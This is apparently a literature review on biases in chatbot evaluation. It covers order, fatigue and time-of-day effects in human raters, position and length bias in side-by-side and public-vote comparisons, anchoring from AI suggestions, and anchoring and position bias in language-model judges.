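Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, used the data from *Annotation Sensitivity* to look for gradual changes in labels over a batch. The data came from 908 Prolific workers, who judged batches of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive".

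Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be responsible for the decline, but they could not test this because everyone who worked on a batch saw its tweets in the same random order. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the labels would show a decline even if the workers judged every tweet the same way.

This also makes the result less certain than the reported p < 0.001 suggests. The analysis treated 44,550 labels as independent, although they described only 3,000 tweets, each in a fixed position. Suppose the share of workers who call a tweet offensive has a standard deviation of 0.35 across tweets. The standard error of the slope would then be about 0.00044, nearly three times the reported figure, and the decline in offensive labels would be about two standard errors. That is some evidence of an order effect, but the decline could realistically be due to chance.

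The layout of the questions affected ratings more than position in the batch did. At the start of a batch, workers called an estimated 55% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and about 62% when they were on successive screens.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students over a much longer job, labelling the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which may mean they were paying less attention.

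Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets that they labelled more than a day apart. But the gaps were not randomly assigned. Later batches had longer gaps and coincided with tests and deadlines, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effects of tiredness or loss of interest. The students may also have been sitting together when they labelled 901 tweets almost simultaneously. The researchers say the students worked independently, but even a little conversation could have raised their agreement.

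### Time of day, fatigue and first labels at Bing

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of these effects, analysed hundreds of millions of labels from routine work at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For most of the analyses, trained workers rated web pages for a given search on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Bing paid these workers by the hour and regularly checked their labels.

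| Feature of the work | Difference in the labels |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.8 to +2.7 points from the average |
| Day of the week | −1.0 to +1.2 points from the average |
| Time since the session began | +1.1 points per hour |
| Seeing the same website again | +0.5 points each time |
| Working on several kinds of task in a day | 0.3% lower accuracy on test items per extra kind |
| Page of search results shown on the left | chosen about 2% more often by experienced workers |

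Workers gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 in the morning. The hour still affected scores after the researchers adjusted for differences in worker leniency, so strict people working at night don't fully explain the low scores. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If workers rated one version's results before dawn and the other's around noon, the difference in timing could outweigh the difference in quality. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by collecting ratings for a new model weeks after those for the old one.

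A score at Bing once moved by about 1.5 points almost overnight, when it normally varied by about 0.1. The change came mainly from workers in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival. The score returned to normal after workers supplied a new set of labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect that fasting or changes in routine caused the shift, but they never interviewed the workers.

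As a session went on, workers gave slightly higher scores, varied their scores less and spent less time on each label. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, because a tired worker may assume a page is adequate instead of checking it. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study also found fewer problems later in a batch. If fatigue explains both results, workers who rate many chatbot responses may overlook more errors towards the end. But fatigue can't fully explain the Bing results, because scores fell during late-night sessions instead of rising.

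### What the Bing records can show

Researchers can detect small differences in a large set of records, but they can't tell from its size what caused them, because workers choose when to start, when to stop and how many kinds of task to take on. For example, workers who took on more kinds of task were less accurate, but they may have switched because they were doing badly. Thomas and colleagues make no causal claim about this.

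Adjusting for each worker's leniency removes stable differences between people, but not differences between a person's normal days and the days when they work at 4 a.m., or between the pages available at different hours. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish workers' lasting tendencies from passing influences such as fatigue and distraction. The most direct way to see the latter is to have the same person label the same item more than once, but ordinary work records rarely include repeated labels.

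In the evidence on anchoring, later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" when the first label in a session was "perfect", and 9% more likely to be "bad" when the first was "bad". Differences in leniency could produce this pattern without any anchoring, because workers varied widely, with estimated averages from 7 to 79 points.

Thomas and colleagues found better evidence of anchoring in how labels changed over a session. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the match faded to chance level after about ten labels. A worker's stable leniency would not fade like this, but a passing mood would, so the first label may still not have caused the later ones. Bing shuffled the pages, so a worker's mood could not affect which page came first. Researchers could therefore check whether the first label mattered by grouping sessions by the quality of the first page,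 as rated by other workers.

Experiments that controlled the quality of the first documents found effects in opposite directions. Thomas and colleagues describe one by Scholer and colleagues in which workers first judged 20 documents of high, medium or low quality. Those who began with high-quality documents labeled the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale. Shokouhi and colleagues found assimilation when workers judged just two documents in a row. A long run of good items may raise a worker's standard while a single item acts as an anchor, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

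The figures on left-side bias have a firmer basis because Bing controlled which page of results appeared on each side. It showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. Workers chose the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. The effect was much smaller among experienced workers, about 2% over roughly 5,000 pairs of pages.

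### Evidence from chatbot evaluations

*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on chatbots. Each Mechanical Turk worker had text conversations with six different chatbots and rated each conversation on seven qualities immediately afterwards. The researchers shuffled the order of the chatbots and did not tell workers which was which. They ran the evaluation twice, and the ten chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs.

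An evaluation can therefore rank chatbots consistently even if order effects are present, because shuffling turns most of them into noise that averages out over hundreds of conversations. A bias that was the same in both runs would also leave the correlation high. The chatbots were much weaker than current ones and differed a lot in quality, which makes a stable ranking easier to get.

The same design could directly test for contrast. One of the six chatbots gave random, garbled replies, which the researchers used to catch careless workers. Conversations held just after one with this chatbot should get higher scores than others if there is contrast, and lower scores if there is assimilation. Since the order was random, a difference would be good evidence that the previous conversation caused it. This would measure effects between conversations, not recency within one.

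Some chatbot researchers try to limit the effects of time. For *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), which compares evaluation methods, workers in the United States gave ratings only on weekdays, from roughly 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time. The researchers spread the pairwise comparisons over several weeks to smooth out differences between days, but did not measure how much the hour or day would have affected ratings without these precautions.

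Order effects are even harder to find in the preference data that developers use for training. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful work could shift what raters prefer, and that raters working under the same conditions might shift together. They describe how to test this hypothesis but present no data from raters. They note that the available datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater, and usually omit how long the person had been working and what they had seen before. Without the rater's identity, researchers can't find that person's previous judgement, so they can't even fit Mathur and colleagues' regression.

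Collecting this information does not have to be difficult. Annotators for *WarBias* (2026), which tests language models for stereotypes about veterans and displaced people, used a web application that recorded the position and time of every response. A chatbot developer who kept the same records, with an anonymous code for each worker, could check for most of the effects found at Bing.

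## Side-by-side comparisons and swapped orders

Workers who only choose the better of two responses don't score either one, so they have no reference score to anchor on and can't score more generously than other workers. But the order or left-right placement of the responses can still bias their choice, as can a visible difference in length.

### Why researchers moved away from scores

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) argues for comparing whole conversations instead of scoring them on a Likert scale. Workers differ in leniency, and the first chatbots they rate influence how they score later ones. A team therefore can't compare its own chatbot's average of 3.2 with the 3.0 another team got for an older chatbot, and has to pay for new ratings of the older one as well.

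Side-by-side comparisons cancel out biases that shift both ratings equally. Suppose a worker thinks response A deserves 70 and response B 60. A more generous worker who adds 15 points to everything would give them 85 and 75, and still choose A. A bad mood or a late hour doesn't change the choice either, if it lowers both ratings equally. However, as with best-worst ranking, researchers can't tell from the choice how good either response is.

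Li and colleagues proposed a method in which a worker reads two finished conversations side by side, with one speaker in each highlighted, and answers a question such as "Which speaker sounds more human?" Ties aren't allowed. The first pair is a test in which one highlighted speaker is a person and the other is a weak chatbot. The researchers exclude workers who don't prefer the person.

They chose the wording of their questions by trying 13 versions, with about 20 answers to each. Agreement on which speaker was more interesting ranged from 69.6% to 86.7% across the versions. This is weak evidence that the wording mattered, because with so few answers a gap of 17 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, and each task used a single pair of conversations.

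Comparisons were better than Likert scores at telling chatbots apart in some conversations but not in others. When the speakers discussed a topic in depth, comparisons showed a significant difference in eight of ten pairings and Likert scores in six. In casual conversations, nine pairings had Likert scores for how engaging the speakers were. Those scores showed a significant difference in five pairings, and comparisons in only three. Comparisons showed a significant difference in all nine when each chatbot talked to itself, but this method can give misleading rankings. One chatbot ranked in the middle when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself, because its conversations with itself quickly broke down.

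Comparisons can also reveal differences that are too small for a coarse scale to show. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for training chatbots in which annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators consistently preferred one response. Those preferences may reflect small differences in quality, but they could also come from the responses' length or position, which are most likely to decide a choice when two responses are about equally good.

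### Five methods and four related chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared methods directly in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They used four versions of a chatbot called BlenderBot, all much weaker than current chatbots. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters and had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in every reply. The other three each differed from it in one main respect:

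- one had no minimum length, so its replies were usually much shorter
- one had only 90 million parameters
- one had learned only from Reddit, without further training on conversations, and its replies often made less sense in context.

Crowd workers played a character and exchanged six messages with a chatbot. In one method, they saw two replies at each turn and chose one, which then became part of the conversation. In another, they talked to a single chatbot and marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting. The same workers rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end, which the researchers treated as a third method. In the other two methods, workers compared finished conversations, in which the chatbots had talked either to people or to themselves.

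The table shows how often the main version beat each of the others. The ranges cover three questions put to workers: which chatbot they preferred, which was more human and which was more interesting.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply at each turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Comparing whole conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
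| Comparing chatbots' conversations with themselves | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Marking each reply separately | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Scoring each conversation separately | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

No method was best for all three pairs. When the chatbots' responses differed in length, all three kinds of comparison gave the main version a higher win rate than separate judgements did. The longer-winded chatbot won 77% to 85% of the time when workers compared whole conversations, but only 52% to 65% of the time when they judged each chatbot separately.

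These percentages are not all directly comparable. For the methods that judged each turn, the researchers counted the chatbot that did better on most turns as the winner of the whole conversation, which exaggerates small advantages. Workers chose the longer reply in only 63% to 68% of individual turns. For the method that scored chatbots separately, the researchers drew a random score for each chatbot and counted how often the main version's was higher. The two scores usually came from different workers, so differences in how leniently workers scored pushed the result towards 50%.

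### A real difference or a taste for length

Leniency alone can't plausibly explain the gap between separate scores and comparisons. The longer-winded chatbot averaged 4.19 for preference, 4.49 for humanness and 4.22 for interestingness, compared with 4.02, 4.22 and 3.76 for the shorter one. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 1, these differences give win rates of 55%, 58% and 63%, close to those in the table. Removing leniency would raise them to between 77% and 85% only if leniency accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores.

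Part of the remaining gap may arise because workers who liked both chatbots could give both the top score of 5, and averages above 4 suggest that many did. A comparison would then reveal a preference that the scores had hidden. Another explanation, suggested by Smith and colleagues, is that differences in length are much more obvious when two conversations are side by side.

The Reddit-only chatbot scored 0.89 to 0.99 points below the main version, a gap two to five times as large as the one between the main version and the version with shorter replies. But when workers compared whole conversations, the main version beat the Reddit-only chatbot 54% to 70% of the time, less often than it beat the one with shorter replies. If comparing whole conversations only removed noise, the main version should have beaten the Reddit-only chatbot more often.

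However, the workers who compared whole conversations had not taken part in them, so they may have missed nonsensical answers that the person asking the question would notice. Workers who chose between replies during their own conversations favoured the main version over the Reddit-only one 85% to 93% of the time. Length may therefore have influenced the comparisons of whole conversations so much partly because workers were reading other people's conversations, and not only because they saw two at once.

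A preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake. Workers who chose the longer replies often used words such as "detailed" and "information" in their reasons, while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". In casual conversation, a longer reply can give the other person more to respond to. Workers also didn't always favour length. On the first turn, straight after the worker's "Hi!", they preferred the longer-winded chatbot in only 40% of choices and picked it as the more human one in only 38%. Each figure comes from a few dozen choices, but both make sense if a brief greeting is the more natural reply.

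An experiment could separate the two explanations by padding a response without adding information. Some workers would score the original and the padded version separately, and others would compare them. If the padded version won the comparison but scored no higher on its own, even on a scale that left room for a higher score, comparison would be magnifying a preference for longer responses.

### Later turns and different days

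Because the same workers marked every reply and then scored the whole conversation, Smith and colleagues could also look for a recency effect. They used a regression to predict the final score from the marks for each of the six turns. Marks for later turns generally had larger coefficients, so a good reply near the end went with a higher final score than an equally good one near the start.

The researchers call this a possible recency bias, but there are other explanations. Early turns were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot, so a sensible worker would give them less weight. A worker who was already annoyed before the last reply might also rate both that reply and the whole conversation lower, even if the reply was fine. Researchers could test for recency by inserting the same bad reply at a random turn and checking whether it lowers the final score more when it comes late.

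Separate ratings also depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, perhaps because different workers were available. Smith and colleagues don't report the size of these shifts, but considered them serious enough to collect separate ratings for all four chatbots at the same time. In a comparison, the same worker judges both chatbots at once, so a day when workers are stricter affects both.

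### The swap test

Side-by-side comparisons can introduce position bias. Workers comparing search pages at Bing, for example, favoured the left side. Li and colleagues checked for this bias by showing conversations from the same chatbot on both sides, and workers chose each side about half the time. This result rules out a large bias but not a small one, since 100 such choices have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

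In a swap test, researchers show the same pairs in both orders. Suppose that response A wins 58% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Two simple formulas separate the response from its position:

Order-free share = (share when first + share when second) / 2 = (58 + 50) / 2 = 54%

Position effect = (share when first − share when second) / 2 = (58 − 50) / 2 = 4 points

A wins 54% of comparisons when the two orders are averaged, with 4 points more when it is shown first and 4 points fewer when it is shown second. A developer who always showed A first would report a 58% win rate and think A's lead over an even split was 8 points instead of 4.

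Showing each response first in half of the comparisons brings A's overall share back to 54%, without anyone having to calculate the position effect. The individual choices are still biased, as the individual translation scores were. In this example, position determines about 8 choices in every 100.

Researchers would need about 600 comparisons in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the two orders. The effect also varies with the pair. Position is unlikely to change a choice between a correct answer and gibberish, so a test on easy pairs is weak evidence of how position affects close ones.

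### A small advantage for the second response

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the rest, their average preference rounded to zero. Response 2 therefore won 53.3% of the roughly 7,100 tasks with a winner, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have made a stronger impression because annotators read it last, but they also point out that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. The same annotators scored both responses before choosing, so the order could have affected the scores as well. A similar gap would be good evidence that the second responses really were better if different people had scored each response alone.

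Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap. Annotators called Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. A position bias would produce this pattern, since it would matter most when the responses are close, but so would a small difference in quality between the models. If position explains the whole gap, its effect is about 3.3 points either way. Repeating some of the tasks with the responses swapped would show whether the gap comes from position or quality.

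### Why unchanged choices are hard to interpret

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Three paid workers judged each pair of responses on a smartphone, choosing either response or a tie, and the majority decided the verdict. The researchers repeated about 1,970 pairs with the order of the responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, so they concluded that position bias was very low.

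Random errors also change verdicts, so the rate of unchanged verdicts does not measure position bias. Suppose there is no position bias and each verdict picks the more popular response 95% of the time. Two verdicts on the same pair will then match in 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of cases. The rate would also be 90% if there were no random error and judges picked the first response both times in the other 10% of cases. A response's share of the verdicts would then be 5 points above its average for the two orders when it was shown first, and 5 points below when it was shown second.

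A low rate of unchanged choices is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example, A wins 58% of the time in one order and 50% in the other. If all the pairs are equally close and the two choices are independent, A wins both times in 29% of cases (0.58 × 0.50) and B in 21% (0.42 × 0.50), so half the choices are unchanged. Without position bias, A would win 54% of the time in both orders and 50.3% of choices would be unchanged, so a 4-point position effect lowers the rate by only 0.3 points.

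Majority voting also makes the verdicts more consistent than individual choices. If each person picks the more popular response 86% of the time, a majority of three picks it 95% of the time. Two majority verdicts then match in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for two choices by one person. Many of the models in *PARIKSHA* also differed greatly in quality, which makes repeated verdicts likely to agree.

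The direction of the changes is more informative. If random error is the only cause, judges who change their minds should pick the response shown first both times about as often as they pick the one shown second both times. Researchers can also repeat some pairs in the same order. If 10% of those verdicts change as well, swapping did not increase the rate of change. Researchers should count ties separately, since a change from A to a tie is a weaker sign of bias than a change from A to B.

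In Watts and colleagues' study, each model appeared equally often as the first and the second option, and the judges didn't noticeably favour either position. That supports the conclusion of low position bias better than the 90% figure does. Some model judges are much less stable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose a winner.

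### Length in public votes

The largest collections of human comparisons come from public voting sites. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the best known, a free website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The voters are volunteers judging answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, but they aren't paid to read carefully. Their votes are therefore only indirect evidence about paid crowd workers.

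To estimate the effect of length, researchers add it to the statistical model that ranks the chatbots:

Log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × difference in length

The coefficient *c* measures how much the odds favour the longer answer when the two chatbots are equally strong. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length mattered much more than headers, lists or bold text. A later analysis of the same site, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), gives coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. Differences in length and headers are measured in standard deviations, so between equal chatbots, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, and one with one standard deviation more headers would win 51%.

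*SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, a similar site for models that search the web. The researchers had converted all the answers to a standard format and concluded that their data had less length bias. They may be right, but the coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation in length. If the standard format made the answers more similar in length, one standard deviation would be fewer words, and the coefficient would be smaller even if voters cared just as much about each extra word.

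Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, in the company's own chat application, a response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw percentages also include any real advantage of the models that write more. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which studied answers to research questions, found that length was associated with a 21.4% change in win rate, while its measure of differences in content had no significant effect.

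Length matters less once an answer is long. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Among shorter answers, being one standard deviation longer than the rival was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning. Among longer answers, the figure was 6.3%. This is consistent with voters wanting a complete answer but seeing little value in extra text.

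### Formatting in public votes

The same study found that voters favoured answers with more bold text. After adjustment for other formatting, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, though, and the figure fell to 11.0% after the researchers also adjusted for length and language. An 11.0% increase in odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. A varied vocabulary had a stronger association, at 16.8%, even though voters have to read an answer to notice it.

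These small associations had a large effect on the ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Better models may organise their answers more clearly, and the adjustment would then remove part of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests that measure models' abilities without using votes. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of these changes was clearly different from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can tell bias from quality.

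Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the model with all the features, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single exchange and 3.1% after several. Voters who continue a conversation may be judging the content more closely, but because they choose to continue, they may also differ from other voters in what they ask or how much they care. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site's data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

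The same description suggests that fast responses may seem more reliable. But Scale AI found that users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. It suggests that users took the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

The first-listed model won 49.94% of the Compar:IA votes that had a winner, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. This suggests that position matters little there, but the researchers also describe the data as balanced by construction. If that means someone shuffled the labels "A" and "B" after the vote, the result would be close to 50% even if voters favoured one side of the screen.

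Single votes are noisy. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 of the site's comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the users knew what they were looking for and the experts had to infer it.

Paid judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *PARIKSHA*, they chose the longer of two answers somewhat more often. This tendency grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers often contained gibberish, which would mean that the judges were reading the answers.

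## AI suggestions to raters, and AI models as raters

Raters in these studies mostly worked without help from a model. A developer can save effort by having a language model propose a label, score or summary for workers to check, or by replacing the workers with a model judge. Either way, the model's errors can end up in the ratings.

### Anchoring or justified reliance

Workers who check a suggested score have to think about it, so it can anchor them much as a reference score can. Suppose a worker would rate a response 60 without a suggestion, but sees an AI model's score of 80 and enters 70. This could be anchoring, but it could also be sensible. If the model's scores are about as accurate as the worker's and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is a better estimate than either.

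An experiment can separate the two by varying whether the suggestion is right and including a group that sees no suggestion. The figures below are invented.

| Suggestion shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Right | 90% |
| Wrong | 40% |

Right suggestions raise workers' accuracy here from 70% to 90%, and wrong ones lower it to 40%, so suggestions help overall as long as more than 60% of them are right. If the model is right 80% of the time, workers who see its suggestions reach 80% accuracy. Without the group that saw no suggestions, a researcher couldn't tell whether the 40% was due to wrong suggestions misleading people or to hard items.

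Workers may still rely on suggestions too much or too little. A worker who relies on them sensibly should follow an accurate model more often than an inaccurate one. Researchers could also tell workers that the suggestions are random. Any remaining influence on their ratings would then be anchoring.

Even when workers have good reason to rely on a suggestion, showing the same one to a whole panel can bias all their ratings in the same direction. If the suggestion is 20 points too high and each worker moves halfway towards it, their ratings share a bias of 10 points. A summary can have a similar effect by leaving things out, as some workers noticed with GPT-4's summaries of film conversations.

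### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how 2,784 Prolific workers check suggestions. Workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, not chatbot responses. Each table came with a figure attributed to "the AI", and workers said whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they controlled which were wrong.

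They randomly varied three features of the task:

- whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75.

The results come from the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected everything 57%.

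Requiring workers to type in a correction made them reject fewer of the suggested figures, as the researchers had predicted. They missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but accuracy did not differ after adjustment for workers' characteristics and time on the task. The requirement would have done more harm if more of the suggestions had been wrong.

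Starting with three wrong figures from the AI had no meaningful effect on workers' later answers. Workers may have judged each figure afresh, or they may not have noticed the errors and so had no reason to lose trust in the AI. The bonus made no meaningful difference either.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 workers had completed a survey of these attitudes at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more wrong figures than sceptics and were less accurate, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes could not be assigned at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

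It is unclear how much of this is anchoring, because every group saw suggestions. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They might have made the same mistakes without suggestions. In one table that needed specialist knowledge, only 21% of workers accepted the suggested figure, although it was correct. Anchoring can't explain that result, since it would have pulled them towards the right answer.

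### Suggested labels for subjective text

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared workers who saw AI suggestions with workers who saw none. In the main part of the experiment, Prolific workers labelled 200 excerpts from community discussions about COVID-19 in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt and could choose any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". The workers with suggestions saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the answer form.

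| Workers who chose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, no suggestions | Share of GPT-4's labels, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers who saw the suggestions chose them far more often than workers who had not seen them, and they felt more confident. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the group without suggestions, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

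The suggestions changed the labels but may not have made them worse. With 20 labels to consider, unaided workers may have overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion could have reminded them. A majority of workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 when GPT-4's labels appeared as a plain list. The researchers had no independent standard for these subjective labels, so either number could be closer to the truth.

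Including a few suggested labels that plainly don't fit would help distinguish the explanations. Workers who use the suggestions only as reminders would probably reject those labels, whereas workers who are anchored or making little effort might accept them. The same test would work for chatbot ratings if workers saw a model's helpfulness scores instead of labels, including a few scores that are obviously wrong.

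Workers may also consult a chatbot on their own. If they copy its answer, the developer receives a model judge's rating while paying for a human one. If they only read its answer before deciding, it acts as a suggestion the developer can't see. Workers using the same chatbot would tend to agree with one another, so the ICC could be high despite the problem. In an experiment like Schroeder and colleagues', private chatbot use in the group without suggestions would make the groups more alike, so the effect of suggestions would look smaller than it is.

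### Earlier scores shown to model judges

Model judges can also see a score before they give their own. This happens when one model revises a text until another approves it, and the earlier score stays in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect of seeing an earlier score on eight models, all older than the best current ones.

The models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99 so that it was always below the pass mark. They repeated each judgement 100 times at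 each of four settings that control how much the model's output varies.

| Model judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

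The fall in average score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The random prior scores averaged about 2, so if a text deserved a 4, GPT-4.1's fall of 0.41 would have moved the text's score about a fifth of the way towards that average.

But the judges may have been reacting more to being told about an earlier failure than to the number. If they were anchoring on the number, a prior score of 0.5 should lower their ratings more than one of 3.5. In the few combinations of model and task that the researchers examined closely, adding the prior score and the other details changed the judge's scores markedly, but changing the value of the prior score made comparatively little difference. The study also used no prior scores above the pass mark, so it didn't test whether a high one would raise ratings.

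The judges were not told that the prior scores were random, and a person who learned that an earlier draft had failed might reasonably read the revision more critically. Still, a mistaken early score can make later ones worse. In a second test on a company's own data, where people had supplied the correct categories, information about an earlier label blocked 48% of the judge's corrections and changed 10% of its correct answers to the earlier, wrong label.

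The largest standardised effect in the main experiment, 0.71 standard deviations, isn't comparable to the average of 0.825 in the meta-analysis of human anchoring. The standard deviation in the human figure mostly reflects variation between people answering factual questions, while the model's reflects variation between texts and repeated runs of one model. A very consistent model can therefore have a large standardised effect from a small change in its scores. Llama 3.2 3B had the 0.71 effect, although its scores fell only about a third as far as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's.

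Suggested verdicts can affect AI judges even when they look up evidence themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that fetched museum pages to check a response about five objects. The response identified an instrument by its wider family. Without a hint, the judge accepted this as close enough and passed the response. After a false hint, it fetched the same records but treated the detail as a factual error and failed the response. This resembles the selective use of evidence that Strack and Mussweiler proposed for people, though the similarity in output doesn't show that the cause is the same.

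Example verdicts in the instructions can also affect an AI judge's ratings. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge rated answers about videos in two datasets. When most of its examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset and 83% in the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. Examples that were mostly rejections had no matching effect. Only one set of examples consisted mostly of acceptances, so some other feature of that set could be responsible.

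### Swapping the order for model judges

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports that AI judges changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs when the order of the two summaries was reversed. The summaries covered 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote them, one of which also served as a judge, and the researchers made them nearly equal in length. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries.

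The position effect in the table uses the same formula as for human raters and equals half the difference between the two columns before it.

| Judge | Start of the prompt | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article | 52.3% | 1.0% | 25.6 points for first |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries | 7.2% | 25.5% | 9.2 points for second |
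| GPT-4o-mini | Article | 10.7% | 17.3% | 3.3 points for second |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 10.2% | 35.8% | 12.8 points for second |
| GPT-5-mini | Article | 15.4% | 11.7% | 1.9 points for first |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries | 8.4% | 40.2% | 15.9 points for second |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article | 19.3% | 5.9% | 6.7 points for first |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries | 11.3% | 12.3% | 0.5 points for second |

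Most judges favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. Their bias toward the first or second response therefore isn't fixed, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract it.

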